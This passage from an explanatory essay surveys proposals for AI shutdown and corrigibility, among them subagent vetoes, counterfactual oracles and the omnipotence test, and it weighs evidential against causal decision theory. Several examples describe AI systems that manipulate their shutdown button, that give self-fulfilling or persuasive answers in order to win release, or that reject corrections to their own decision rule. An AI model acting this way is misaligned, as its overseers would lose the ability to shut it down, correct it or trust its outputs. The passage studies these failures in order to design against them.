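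*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, by Wentworth and Lorell, uses vetoes instead of weights. The system contains two subagents, one maximising N on the assumption do(up) and the other maximising S on the assumption do(down). Both must agree to any act other than a default. Each is certain that the button will be in the state it assumes, so each is willing to give the other full control in the opposite case. Before the button's state is settled, neither will accept a plan that leaves it worse off than the default.

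A comment on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* claims that the subagents would still agree to manipulate the button. The commenter imagines three equally likely cases:

| | Button goes down | Button stays up | System controls the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent's utility | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Second subagent's utility | 0 | 0 | −6 |

Suppose the two subagents plan to press the button in the third case. The first subagent expects 0 given that the button stays up, and the second expects −3 given that it goes down. If they plan to leave it up, these figures rise to 3 and 0, so both prefer that plan. This calculation uses conditional expectations. If the expectations are calculated using interventions instead, the first subagent expects 2 and the second −2 under either plan, so neither has any reason to care what the system does with the button. When someone pointed out that the calculation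 was "EDT-style rather than CDT-style", the commenter accepted the correction.

The proposal acknowledges that it doesn't prevent the system from killing its operators as a side effect. It also inherits the problem of bad bets, because both subagents treat whether the button is pressed as unrelated to whether anyone wants to press it.

Thornley (2025) instead proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, so that they ignore how likely they are to be shut down at any given time. The designer still has to specify how the agent evaluates a plan for each length. If the agent uses ordinary conditional expectations, it could benefit from arranging to shut down early whenever things go badly.

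### Events the system can't influence

The choice between the two forms is less troublesome if the event is beyond the system's influence. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls such an event "unriggable". Its example of the opposite involves a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. A human checks 1% of the guests, corrects any mistake and penalises the robot by 1. The robot gets 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Its expected reward per guest is about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody.

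One remedy is to make the reward for serving a drink depend on whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. Another is to count only guests whom the human checks at random. In both cases the reward depends on the guest's real age, which the robot can't change.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply the idea to AI systems that only answer questions, which they call oracles. An oracle rewarded for accuracy may choose an answer that makes itself true, or one that persuades its users to release it. Their *counterfactual oracle* gets a reward only when a random event, E, erases its answer before anyone reads it. An automatic system then waits for the true result, F, and scores the answer o against it:

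reward = S(F, o) if E happens, and 0 otherwise

Here S is a scoring rule that gives the highest expected score to an honest estimate. The oracle's best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected result given that nobody reads the answer. If E doesn't happen, the oracle shuts down with no reward before the users see what it wrote, so it gains nothing by manipulating them.

In an experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction, the counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6, and the company earns 7.8 if people read that answer. An oracle rewarded for predicting the actual profit accurately would do best to answer 10.5, because people reading that answer would make the profit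 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

Conditioning on E is safe because a random device decides whether E happens, so erasure is no evidence about anything else, and E(F | E) equals E(F | do(E)). If the users instead chose to erase answers only in quiet weeks, the oracle would predict the profits of quiet weeks. Randomisation removes the difference between the evidential and causal questions here, as it does in a medical trial.

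The design also requires users to carry out whatever the question asks about, even when the answer is erased. If they ask whether a treatment works, for instance, they must still test it. They must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the design as a pair of linked worlds, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. Only the second affects the reward, which removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. In a variant described in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only in the system's model of the world. Users then lose no answers, but the model must be right about what would happen if nobody read them. An oracle trained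 with real erasures can learn this from the data.

Wide control threatens these guarantees because it leaves fewer events that the system can't influence. An oracle that could affect the random device would have an incentive to get its answers erased and to make the results easy to predict.

### If the system could do anything

Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* proposes asking what a program would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any possible outcome. If it would then do serious harm, its designers should treat this as a bug, even if they never expect it to have such power. The article compares this to a rocket program that would crash if four planets lined up, which NASA engineers would fix even if the next such alignment were a century away. Designers can still add barriers that rely on what they think the system can't do, such as a block on its radio signals,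 but only as a second line of defence.

At this limit, nothing outside the agent's control changes what an act leads to, so choosing an act amounts to choosing an outcome. The residual spread is zero, and U(a) is the utility of the chosen outcome. The agent may still care about the past, which it presumably can't change. But it already knows the past, so its act gives it no evidence about what happened. V(a) therefore equals U(a) wherever V(a) is defined.

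An agent that knows every fact also knows what it will do, so the ratio formula defines its evidential score V only for that act. A program that chooses by these scores would need a safe response when one is missing, such as stopping to ask its users. If it filled the gaps with arbitrary numbers, as the agent in the 5-and-10 problem does, it might do almost anything with its unlimited power.

For a causal agent, the test mainly checks the utility function. The corrected shutdown system would fail if N were badly wrong, because it would bring about the outcome that N ranks highest. But the test wouldn't reveal the arm that presses the button on tails. An agent has no reason to use the arm if it already knows how the coin will land or can choose the result. The arm is attractive only to a system that controls its button but is uncertain about the coin, so a design could pass at the limit of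 knowledge and control and still fail before reaching it.

A commenter on the article asks whether the test should also cover cases in which only one part of a system becomes omniscient, but thinks this is ambitious and doubts that large gaps between the parts would arise unnoticed. The reply is that a well-designed system should detect such a gap and stop. Checking uneven combinations of power seems worthwhile at least for off-buttons, because the arm needs only control of the button and a view of the coin.

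### Do designers need the right theory?

Soares and Fallenstein argue that designers need a theory of what the best decision is, because tests can't cover every situation a very capable system may meet. They cite an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned tracks on its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the board alone wouldn't have revealed this. Soares and Fallenstein think that someone who can't state what the best decision is, even in theory, is probably not ready to build a system that approximates it.

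They also expect the system's programmers to be among those who can predict it. If the programmers faced the system in a Prisoner's Dilemma, predicted its choice with 90% accuracy and made the same choice, they would be like the imperfect copy described earlier. An evidential system would then cooperate with them, and a causal one would defect. The theory the system follows would therefore affect how it treats the people trying to control it.

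Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, has made the narrower claim that a CDT system could plausibly be good enough for a limited task, provided it considers only things that are close in space, time and probability, isn't generally superintelligent, and isn't free to modify itself. For more ambitious uses, he expects other agents to exploit it. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $10, and one predictably rejects anything below $9.99. If the other is a causal agent, it will accept the remaining cent because that is better than nothing. Yudkowsky doesn't think a causal agent could avoid this by rewriting itself, because it would see the other agent's policy as something its rewrite can't affect.

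Critics answer that a successor could hide its origins, and that it is unclear how an opponent would decide which systems descend from a causal agent. They also argue that the first system with a decisive advantage could prevent any such opponent from existing. This last reply is strong against threats from rivals, a case in which near-total influence makes the theories agree. It is weaker in the off-button case, because the conditional system builds its arm even when it has no rival. Yudkowsky also argues that designers should understand a theory one step more sophisticated than the one they use, so that they know which restrictions keep the simpler system safe.

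Another objection is that philosophers are debating which acts are rational, whereas a designer has to choose an algorithm for a machine. Someone can accept CDT and still refuse to build a machine that follows it, because building a different one may have better effects. On this view, few philosophers who favour CDT would want an AI system that always takes both boxes, so engineers can leave the debate to philosophers.

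The off-button example partly supports this objection. Designers can see that 0.9 is a bad guide to what the arm achieves without choosing between EDT and CDT. Building a system that uses the conditional score would both cause pointless shutdowns and be evidence of them, so it is a bad choice under both theories.

But the two questions are not always separate, because the designer's own decision theory can determine which algorithm to build. Suppose two distant teams reason alike, and each is about to build a system that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the other team's system. A causal designer treats the other team's choice as fixed and builds a system that defects, while an evidential designer expects the teams to choose alike and builds one that cooperates. Defenders of research on decision theory add that their main worry is that nobody yet understands decision-making well enough,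 rather than that someone will install CDT by mistake. They see the strange advice of both theories as a sign of this.

Designers might not know what to build even if they knew which decision theory was correct for ideal reasoners. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says he partly holds that an updateless form of EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner. But real systems have irregular beliefs, and he thinks that naively treating one as ideal "leads to catastrophe". He thinks CDT seems better suited to getting the right answer despite such beliefs. In the same conversation, Demski expects this conflict to disappear once there is a concept of rationality that works as good advice for real agents.

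A system judges any proposed correction to its decision procedure by the procedure it already has, so even a capable system may fail to find and correct the faults in that procedure, though some people expect it to. A causal agent that rewrites itself would still ignore correlations from before the rewrite. The system with the arm would reject a switch to causal scores, because keeping its present rule and building the arm scores 0.9, while a successor that left the button alone would score only 0.5.

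Designers could instead have the system investigate decision theory before it relies on any particular rule. Yudkowsky doubts this would be reliable if the designers don't know how to solve the problem themselves, since they couldn't tell whether the method they gave the system leads to the right answer. The system might also make an irreversible mistake before it finished investigating. For example, it might spend so long simulating another agent that the other agent gains from committing to a one-sided deal.
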